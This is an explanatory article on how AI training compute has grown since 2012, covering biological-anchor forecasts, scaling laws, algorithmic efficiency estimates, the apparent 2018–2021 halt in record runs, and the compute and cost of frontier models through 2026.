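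Assumptions about hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency matter as much as the estimate of the brain's computing power. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's compute requirements but replaced her figures for these three inputs with ones from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. This moved the median forecast from 2050 to about 2090.

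In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward to about 2040 and raised her probability of its arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She now thought a model would only need to automate most AI research to have a transformative effect, which made short training examples more likely to suffice. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

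Cotra's largest error was about algorithms. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition and, to be cautious, assumed slower progress than they had measured. According to Astral Codex Ten, algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, compared with the 30% a year she had assumed. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is well past the lifetime anchor but only a thousandth of the short-horizon median. Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. Replacing the assumed growth rates with measured ones moves the median to 2030.

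## Whether fast compute growth means weak returns

In the brain comparisons, fast compute growth is a reason for optimism about AI progress, because it brings a threshold closer. Garfinkel thought that without a threshold, it was more naturally a reason for pessimism. He argued that people surprised by OpenAI's finding had underestimated how much compute had gone into the progress since 2012, and so had overestimated how much progress each increase in compute produces. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last, because such fast growth soon becomes unaffordable. He expected that if compute was a main driver of progress, progress would slow "pretty soon", at a point that would disappoint people.

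Garfinkel regarded this as roughly the default interpretation, because people usually worry when a field's inputs rise quickly. In drug research, the pattern is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Research spending has grown exponentially and drug-discovery technology has improved, but the rate of new drugs has stayed about the same. He also cited work on farming and chip making by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In a passage that Hernandez and Brown quote, Bloom and colleagues estimate that sustaining Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

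The chip example supports only half of Garfinkel's argument. An 18-fold rise over about 45 years is less than 7% a year. The industry could afford that, so chips kept improving for decades despite falling returns. Weak returns stop progress only when the input can't keep growing, and training compute could not keep growing at the 2018 rate for long.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose AI gained 30 points on a capability scale in five years, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. One forecaster believes compute grew 1,000-fold in that time, or three tenfold increases, and so calculates that each added 10 points. Another knows that compute grew about 300,000-fold, or about 5.5 tenfold increases, and calculates that each added about 5.5 points.

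Both expect the cost of the largest training run to rise from $10 million to $20 billion, Carey's ceiling for a company, and then stay there. They also expect compute per dollar to keep growing 49% a year.

| | Believes 1,000-fold | Knows 300,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold increase | 10 | 5.5 |
| Points per year before the ceiling | 6 | 6 |
| Years until the ceiling | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Points per year after the ceiling | 1.7 | 0.9 |
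| Total points after ten years | 50 | 27 |

Until spending reaches the ceiling, the two forecasters expect the same progress. Lower returns alone do not change a forecast if compute keeps growing as before. Their forecasts diverge once growth slows. After ten years, both expect compute to have increased about 100,000-fold, because the budget and chip prices determine that increase, but the second expects little more than half as much progress from it as the first does.

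The argument therefore applies to someone who already knew roughly how much AI had progressed and had misjudged only the compute. Someone who had not followed the field closely might instead conclude that AI had progressed further than they realised. The argument is also weak if an ability appears only above some threshold of compute, since modest gains below the threshold are then poor evidence of what happens above it.

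The argument that fast compute growth means weak returns also does not apply to someone who has measured the returns directly. If controlled experiments had shown that each tenfold increase in compute would bring 10 points, learning that compute was growing by 1.1 factors of ten a year, instead of 0.6, would raise the forecast from 6 points a year to 11. There was little evidence of this kind when OpenAI published the trend, but two papers in 2020 supplied much more.

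### The compute behind each gain in accuracy

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, examined 1,058 research papers to see how much computation better results had required. On ImageNet, they found that the number of operations in one pass through a network rose with about the ninth power of performance:

computation ∝ (1 / error rate)^9

Halving the error rate therefore took 2^9, or about 500, times as much computation. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent, 7 to 13.9, corresponds to a range of 128 to about 15,000 times. Statistical theory suggested that the exponent could be as low as 4, in which case halving the error rate would take 16 times as much computation.

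Thompson and colleagues also estimated the total work done by the hardware, which is closer to training compute. The exponent by this measure was about 14 for ImageNet and 7.7 for answering questions about a text. It was around 50 for detecting objects in pictures, recognising names in text, and translating. With an exponent of 50, cutting the error rate by a tenth takes nearly 200 times as much computation.

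"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" (2020) projected that lowering the ImageNet error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much computing and raise the cost from about $1 million to $100 billion. The projection was meant to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, not to predict that anyone would spend that much.

These results support Garfinkel's suspicion that returns had been weak, at least on the benchmarks of the 2010s. But they come from comparing published systems that differed in many ways besides compute, and compute explained only 43% of the variation in ImageNet performance. Researchers trying to set a record also had little reason to minimize the compute they used. The exponents are therefore a better guide to how much compute the field had been using than to how much a well-planned training run would need.

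### Scaling laws for language models

Researchers can measure returns more directly by fitting a scaling law to controlled experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many Transformers of different sizes on the same kind of text.

They measured performance by the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. For models of the best size for their compute, they found

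loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day gives a loss of 2.66, and ten give 2.37. The model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 7% to 9.4%. Every further tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

This was the direct measurement that Garfinkel's argument lacked. The returns were small but very regular, and the formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. A forecaster could use it to predict a larger model's loss without knowing how fast the largest runs had been growing.

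Later work changed the formula in two ways. The first was in how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending a tenfold increase on a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and found that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had used the same compute on four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the data.

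The second change was a floor. Even a perfect model can't always predict the next word, so Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputed some of the original estimates and their confidence intervals, and its refit puts the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

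*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explained most of the disagreement between the two studies. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model, and many of their models were small. Their formula for loss also had no floor. With a floor, the part of the loss above it falls with an exponent of 0.155 to 0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute reduces that part by 30 to 34%.

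Whether those returns look weak depends on the measure. In the refitted formula, a model that made the best use of GPT-3's compute would have a loss of 1.99, only 0.18 above the floor. Ten times as much compute would remove a third of that 0.18 but lower the total loss by 3%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise notes that large increases in compute may bring only modest reductions in loss, and cautions that the slope can differ between ranges of compute.

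A small change in loss can matter a lot. The original and refitted formulas put Chinchilla's loss only 1.3 to 2.4% below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, which was more than seven percentage points above Gopher's score. Garfinkel's argument works only if progress is measured on a scale where equal steps are equally important, and neither loss nor the ImageNet error rate is one.

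### Algorithmic efficiency

Dividing all the progress by the growth in compute also credits compute with gains that came from better algorithms. Hernandez and Brown measured those gains by retraining popular image-recognition networks and counting the compute each successive network needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. That accuracy was 79.1% on ImageNet, with five guesses allowed per picture.

By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. The newer network needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations in each pass. The 44-fold figure depends somewhat on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

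Progress was faster in translation, where the Transformer matched a 2014 system in 2017 with 61 times less compute. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth in compute to estimate that "effective compute" had risen 7.5 million-fold. By this estimate, matching the largest systems of 2018 with 2012 methods would have taken about 7.5 million times as much compute as the largest runs of 2012.

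In one way this strengthens Garfinkel's point, since compute accounts for even less of the progress. But better algorithms don't require a larger training budget, so they can keep helping after spending reaches its ceiling, and the faster they improve, the less a slowdown in compute matters. If efficiency doubles every 16 months in the invented example, both before and after the measurement, the better-informed forecaster expects 33 points over the next ten years instead of 27. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the forecast is 43 points.

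Estimates of the rate vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Compute efficiency therefore improved about 2.8-fold a year, but growth in compute contributed even more to performance over the period.

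In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho put the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This is Ho's personal best guess, not an official Epoch AI estimate. It covers pretraining and the later stages of training, and counts better data as well as better algorithms. Ho thinks better data may account for most of the improvement.

Other estimates lie near or beyond the ends of that range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16- to 60-fold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, based on the most efficient models to reach each level of capability.

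The higher estimates measure progress in matching existing abilities, which can be much easier than reaching them first. For example, a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. This reduces the compute needed to reproduce an ability, but doesn't show that anyone could have reached it first with so little. But Hernandez and Brown argued that their own method underestimates progress because it misses the improvements that make a new ability feasible at all.

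### Gains that depend on scale

Some algorithmic progress may also depend on compute continuing to grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text. According to Ho's account of the experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The advantage grew because the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased.

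Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the change from LSTMs to an early Transformer increases efficiency 352-fold. Dividing compute better between parameters and data multiplies that gain by 3.7, and the remaining improvements multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one old invention can therefore look like a steady stream of new ones if researchers keep using it in larger runs. If the runs stopped growing, much of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too.

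That would bring back much of Garfinkel's pessimism. However, the largest experiments used only around 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to modern models requires extrapolating over at least four orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by an advantage that appears only at larger scale.

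So far, progress has not slowed as Garfinkel expected, even though compute for frontier language models has grown less than half as fast since 2020 as the 2018 trend. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Garfinkel had made an exception for major changes in how the field worked, and reasoning models, which also use more compute when answering, are arguably such a change.

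### The best-funded teams and everyone else

Garfinkel added that OpenAI's data describe only the projects with the most resources. The data matter a great deal if progress depends on what the team with the most compute can do, but much less if it depends on how much compute a typical talented researcher has.

The choice can reverse the conclusion about returns. Suppose typical researchers' compute had only kept pace with Moore's law, rising sevenfold while the largest runs grew 300,000-fold. If their work produced the 30 points in the example, each tenfold increase in their compute would have added about 35 points instead of 5.5.

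Both kinds of compute probably matter. Many research groups could have afforded to train the original Transformer in 2017. Training GPT-3, a much larger model based on it, took about 40,000 times as much compute. The 2018 trend measures how quickly the richest developers could scale up an idea, but it is weak evidence of how often researchers would find another idea worth scaling.

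## The apparent halt of 2018 to 2021 and the slower rates later studies found

When OpenAI published its analysis in May 2018, AlphaGo Zero was seven months old and by far the largest run on the chart. No one published a larger one for another two years. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer systems to the chart in 2021 and argued that growth had stalled as soon as the analysis came out. In their own study a year later, Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of ordinary systems had kept doubling about every six months. Much of the difference between the two results comes from how each treats AlphaGo Zero.

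### A record that barely moved

Lyzhov looked for the most ambitious training runs since 2018, including AlphaStar, Google's chatbot Meena and GPT-3, and estimated the compute of each. The largest run of 2021 used less than twice as much compute as the largest of 2018. In the three years before that 2018 run, the record had doubled about ten times. By April 2021, a run on the trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-3 may have cost $5 million to $12 million and chips had not improved much since, so Lyzhov estimated that such a run would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

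The factor of 100 compares GPT-3 with the fitted line, which passes well below AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero itself would have required about 2,400 times GPT-3's compute. Lohn and Musser's version of the line gives a factor of about 45 for the same date. The difference between 45 and 100 is only four months of growth at the 2018 rate, so the two estimates are close.

Carey was right that the trend would break, but it broke long before companies reached the limit of what they could afford. Carey had calculated that they could follow the trend until one experiment cost $20 billion. They fell behind it when the largest run, GPT-3, still cost about $10 million, the same as Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

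Lyzhov's result depended on a few uncertain estimates, above all the one for AlphaStar. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar's training compute at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly eight times that of GPT-3, which would have kept the record roughly on trend. That calculation assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days on 16 TPUs each. DeepMind's later paper described 12 agents, each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs. Lyzhov first calculated 2 × 10^23 FLOP from those details, but this confused single chips with boards of several chips, and the corrected figure was 6 × 10^22. Epoch AI now lists 1.1 × 10^23. Both of the last two figures are below OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, so AlphaStar did not set a record.

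### How much larger was GPT-3 than AlphaGo Zero?

According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lyzhov found that GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. But 3,600 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3 and 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero give a ratio of 1.9. The difference most likely comes from the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which would have to be about 2,400 petaflop/s-days for a ratio of 1.5. That is about 30% higher, an unsurprising gap given how rough OpenAI's estimates were. The dataset behind the 2022 study has an even higher figure for AlphaGo Zero, and no system in it used more compute until August 2021.

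All these figures support Lyzhov's claim of less than one doubling, but they are much less useful for calculating a doubling time. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, so a ratio of 1.9 implies a doubling every 33 months and a ratio of 1.5 implies one every 54 months.

Epoch AI now gives a far lower compute figure for AlphaGo Zero, which probably leaves out the self-play. With that figure, the halt comes earlier. Google's translation system set the record on Epoch's list in September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and three years later the record was only 1.3 times higher. It then rose 36-fold in about eight months, up to GPT-3. From April 2018 to April 2021, when Lyzhov found less than one doubling, the record on Epoch's list doubled between five and six times.

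This shows that one decision about what to count can move a three-year halt by more than a year. Lyzhov could still be right, because the figure for the translation system depends on a guessed multiplier, and the list may not count AlphaStar and AlphaGo Zero in the same way.

### The doubling time depends on where the trend ends

Each doubling time in the next table is based on only two points, AlexNet in September 2012 and a later system. The compute figure for AlexNet is 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and the figures for the 2016 and 2017 systems follow OpenAI's counting method.

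| Last system | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Rise since AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation system | Sept 2016 | 6.8 × 10^21 | 15,000-fold | 3.5 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 340,000-fold | 3.3 months |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 660,000-fold | 4.8 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.1 billion-fold | 5.1 months |

Stopping at AlphaGo Zero gives almost the same result as OpenAI's line of best fit. Continuing to GPT-3 lengthens the doubling time by nearly half, which lowers annual growth from about 12-fold to less than 6-fold. Extending the period by five more years changes the result little, because growth after GPT-3 was close to the average for the whole period. Using Epoch AI's low count for AlphaGo Zero would change the doubling time in the second row to 5.8 months.

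OpenAI's trend ended with AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero because they were the newest large systems when Amodei and Hernandez did the analysis, not because OpenAI chose a misleading end date. But people are more likely to measure a trend just after a spectacular result, and a trend that ends on one will usually look too steep.

### How an outlier creates a boom and then a halt

Suppose the largest training run doubles in size every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, one company spends far more than usual on a single run, making it 32 times larger than the trend predicts. That adds five doublings, so anyone who measures the growth in record runs then finds 15 doublings in 60 months, or one every four months.

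Ordinary runs in this example keep growing at the same rate, but they need 30 months to catch up with the outlier. Nobody breaks the record during that time, so an observer would conclude that growth had stopped. The real gap between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 was 31 months.

The first and last points influence the slope of a fitted line more than those in the middle, though less than they influence a calculation from two end points alone. OpenAI published worked estimates for 11 of the 15 systems on its chart. A least-squares line through those 11 and AlphaGo Zero has a doubling time of 3.3 months. The doubling time is 3.7 months without AlphaGo Zero, and 4.2 months without both AlphaGo Zero and DQN, the very low point from 2013.

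AlphaGo Zero used about 30 times the compute given by the trend line through the other 11 systems, which largely explains why the record then stopped rising. However, the same line reaches about 22,000 petaflop/s-days by GPT-3's release, six times what GPT-3 used. Growth in the compute used for the largest runs had therefore slowed, although AlphaGo Zero made it look as if it had stopped.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 analysis of frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest at their release. It found that AlphaGo Zero and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, "single-handedly warp the trend", making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. After the slowdown, compute grew 3.3-fold a year (doubling every 7 months) with both systems included and 4.2-fold a year (doubling every 5.8 months) without them. The slowdown appeared in both versions, but its date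 was uncertain, plausibly anywhere from October 2016 to August 2019.

There are reasons to leave out the AlphaGo systems, since most of their compute went into self-play and no other model of the time used nearly as much. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, put both above 10^23 FLOP, more than ten times as much as any earlier model, and found nothing on a similar scale until Meena in January 2020. But a measure of how large training runs can get should include the largest ones, and AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 that a company could train on that scale if it wanted to.

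### Sevilla and colleagues' three trends

Sevilla and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of any single system by collecting many more, 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. A system qualified if it learned from data, had reported experimental results, advanced the state of the art and met at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product. Citations take years to accumulate, so the team used judgement to choose the systems from 2020 onwards.

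They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute (log-linear regression). To find the margin of error, they repeated the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between 0.5 and 2.

| Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Ordinary, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
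| Very large, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The very large systems came from large companies and began with AlphaGo in late 2015, at about 100 times the compute of ordinary systems. If they form a separate group, there was no general halt after 2017. In that case, the compute used by ordinary systems kept growing at its usual pace, while that of a few expensive projects started far higher and grew more slowly.

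### How real is the separate group?

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the very large systems by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. For each system they calculated a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of its compute exceeded the average for systems published at around the same time. A cut-off of 0.76 selected roughly the systems they had already chosen.

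This cut-off is low enough that 22% of systems in a single bell-shaped distribution would exceed it by chance. In one of the study's regressions, 19 of the 79 systems from 2016 to 2022 exceeded it, or 24%, so the number of very large systems is no evidence that they are a distinct group. A clear gap between the groups would be better evidence, but Sevilla and colleagues name 13 systems that could reasonably belong to either group, including OpenAI's Dota 2 system and the image generator DALL-E.

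They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" and that the slower growth of the large systems might be noise. Lowering the cut-off to 0.54 raises the number of large systems from 20 to 32 but changes their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. The slower rate therefore doesn't depend much on the exact cut-off, though this doesn't show that two groups exist.

Their main argument for a separate group was that companies had begun spending much more than earlier trends predicted. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These figures support a jump in spending in 2017 better than a continuing trend, since GPT-3 used more compute than AlphaGo Zero at about an eighth of the estimated cost. Part of that difference in cost may only reflect different assumptions about prices.

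Sevilla and colleagues also fitted a line through only the systems that had set a new record, which is closer to what OpenAI wanted to track. For 2016 to 2022, their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two largest AlphaGo systems and 7.5 months without them, but their text gives the first figure as one year. The line without the AlphaGo systems fits much better, explaining 93% of the variation instead of 66%, but it is based on at most nine points. They caution against relying on records because outliers tend to dominate them.

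### Why the rate differs from OpenAI's

The analyses behind the 5.7-month doubling time and OpenAI's 3.4-month one differ in the number of systems, the period covered, and whether the very large systems have a separate trend. An appendix to the study tests these differences by splitting the data at December 2017, when AlphaZero came out. The table shows the resulting doubling times in months.

| Systems | AlexNet to AlphaZero | AlphaZero to February 2022 | Whole period |
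|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Ordinary | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Very large (from September 2015) | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.7 |

A single trend line fitted to the period OpenAI studied gives nearly the same doubling time as OpenAI found, so the number of systems included makes little difference. This is good evidence that Amodei and Hernandez measured the doubling time for that period correctly.

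Sevilla and colleagues thought either of the two remaining explanations was enough. Compute may have followed a single trend, doubling every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months after that. Or there may have been two trends, which OpenAI combined by drawing one line from ordinary systems in 2012 to very large ones in 2017. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation because it fitted the years after 2017 better and because of the jump in spending.

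In the first row of the table, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half. This is possible because the line fitted to the first half ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line fitted to the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. That drop makes a single line fitted to both halves flatter. The first half ends with the AlphaGo systems, whereas the second starts with a wider mix that includes many small models.

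The 5.7-month figure therefore describes compute growth across notable systems in general, including the effect of changes in which systems the dataset contains. OpenAI, by contrast, was tracking the largest runs. The training compute of ordinary systems doubled every 4.2 months after 2017, so it grew rapidly during the supposed halt even though the record for the largest run did not.

The largest runs matter more for forecasting AGI. The imaginary forecaster who gave AGI a 13% chance within five years at the 2018 rate would lower that to 8% if compute doubled every 5.7 months, 5% if it doubled every 9.9 months, and 2% if it doubled every two years, about as slow as Lyzhov's result suggested. Someone who updated towards short timelines in 2018 had good reason to reverse part of that update by 2021, but how much depended on which of these trends would continue.

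### What slowed the largest runs

Sevilla and colleagues suggest four possible causes but don't test them. One is the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, which can't explain the first two years of the apparent halt because the record had already stopped rising by 2018. Another is that some companies may have trained larger models in secret, which nobody can rule out from published papers.

The other two are limited budgets and the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips. The difficulty seems the better explanation, because the largest runs cost only millions of dollars when the halt began. Self-play is easy to spread over thousands of chips, but training one large language model is not, and companies needed time to build the software, clusters and engineering teams. Mistakes are also expensive. After training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test questions in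 the training data, but it could not afford to train the model again.

Epoch AI offers a related explanation for the slowdown around 2018. Until then, experiments had been small compared with the computing power available, so researchers could scale up quickly on modest but growing groups of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits OpenAI's history of the trend, in which growth came mainly from using more chips in parallel. If the explanation is right, the trend reported in 2018 was partly a one-time catch-up, and its speed was a poor guide to later growth.

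The type of system using the most compute also changed. The last three systems on OpenAI's chart all play games, and Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend for such systems. Their interval for the doubling time in games runs from 35.5 months to negative values, which would mean that compute was shrinking. Training compute for language models started far lower and rose much faster. OpenAI's first GPT, from June 2018, used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP according to Epoch AI, and less than two years later GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much. That is a doubling every 1.7 months, twice as fast as the 2018 trend, but this growth did not raise the overall record until GPT-3 passed AlphaGo Zero. From then on, language models drove the growth of the largest training runs.

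## How training compute grew after 2020, who paid, and how the forecasts fared

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than three years after GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 68 times as much as GPT-3. The table lists the main records since GPT-3, using Epoch AI's figures for all but the last, GPT-6 Astra, which is from an October 2026 New York Times analysis. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the Times put OpenAI's first GPT at 18 quintillion operations and GPT-6 Astra at about 50 million times as many, or about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

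| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | – |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.4 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 |
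| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | by September 2026 | about 9 × 10^26 | 1.8 |

Epoch AI's overview of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. But the Times's figure for the first GPT matches Epoch AI's, so their estimates are probably comparable. If so, GPT-6 Astra is the first known model to exceed Carey's median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human childhood, using about 1.6 times that amount.

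The record for training compute rises in jumps. For 14 months, no model is known to have used more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and then Grok 3 used seven times as much. By mid-September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4 came out, GPT-6 Astra was leading Epoch AI's capability index, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Fivefold growth a year would have produced a training run of about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP by then, nearly four times the size of Astra's. The shortfall could be the start of a slowdown or another gap like the one before Grok 3.

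A larger model may already be in training. In April 2026 Elon Musk said that xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. One of these may become Grok 5, which xAI had planned to release in the first quarter of 2026. It had not been released by early December, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Parameter counts alone are not enough to calculate the training compute, and xAI has not said how many tokens the models will be trained on or how many of the parameters will be used for each token.

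### Fivefold a year, give or take

Epoch AI estimated that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 by fitting a line to language models that were among the five largest when released. The 90% confidence interval is 4- to 6-fold, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found growth of 4- to 5-fold a year whether it looked at all notable models, frontier models, the top language models or the top models within leading companies. A fit to 428 notable models since 2010 gives 4.7-fold growth a year.

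The records in the table grew more slowly, by 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4 and about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra. This is probably mainly because GPT-3 used far more compute than most language models of its day. Epoch AI says the trend among the top five has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, so a line that ends near Grok 4 must begin around 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of what GPT-3 used. Starting from GPT-3 therefore makes later growth look slow. The 2018 trend had the opposite bias because it ended on AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large run.

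The individual estimates are also less certain than they were in 2018, when Amodei and Hernandez could confirm most of their numbers with the people who had built the systems. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimated it from secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and places the estimate in its least certain category, where the true value could be about 30 times higher or lower. One of Epoch AI's lists puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and another puts it at 4.6 × 10^26. The lists' figures for GPT-4.5 differ by more than a factor of three.

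Such errors matter less over a long period. If the ratio of Grok 4's compute to GPT-3's were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time between them would be 5.0 or 6.8 months instead of 5.8. Growth since 2025 is harder to judge, because an error that large would exceed the whole increase from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra.

The newest evidence also suggests that training compute is not following the same trend at all the leading companies. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. That limit is a fifth of Grok 4's compute. A commenter on the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

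### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Using 38 frontier language models, Epoch AI found that training time had risen 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Dividing the 5-fold annual growth in compute by 1.4 leaves 3.6-fold a year for the number and speed of the chips, so longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI puts their share since 2018 at about a third, which is hard to reconcile with the recent rates unless run length grew faster, or compute more slowly, between 2018 and 2020.

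Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes larger clusters as probably the most important driver of growth in training compute since 2018, but their apparent importance depends on which models one compares. Google's architecture search used 800 GPUs in 2016, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 16,384 in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose 20-fold while compute rose 17,000-fold, so faster chips and longer runs must account for the remaining factor of 840. This comparison understates the importance of larger clusters, because 800 GPUs was an exceptional number in 2016.

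GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 make a better pair, since one company trained both. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data that Transformer cites. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 of the newer H100 chips, each about three times as good, for 90 to 165 days. Taking the geometric mean of each range for GPT-4.5:

2.5 (chips) × 1.3 (time) × 3 (speed per chip) ≈ 10

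This matches the tenfold rise in Epoch AI's current estimates, though those estimates may well be based on the same details. Here better chips contributed slightly more than extra chips, but with 100,000 chips instead of 63,000, extra chips would have contributed more.

Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, so bigger budgets account for nearly four fifths of the growth in training compute since 2020, measured in orders of magnitude. Cheaper computation accounts for the rest. Spending therefore mattered more than better hardware, as it had before 2018.

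### What the dearest runs cost

The best-documented estimate of a recent run's cost is for Grok 4. Epoch AI calculates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, each equal to one H100 chip running for an hour. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, the run cost $490 million. Adding the cost of electricity to a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of its working life the run used, gives the same total. The run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which cost $25 million to $62 million at the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumes.

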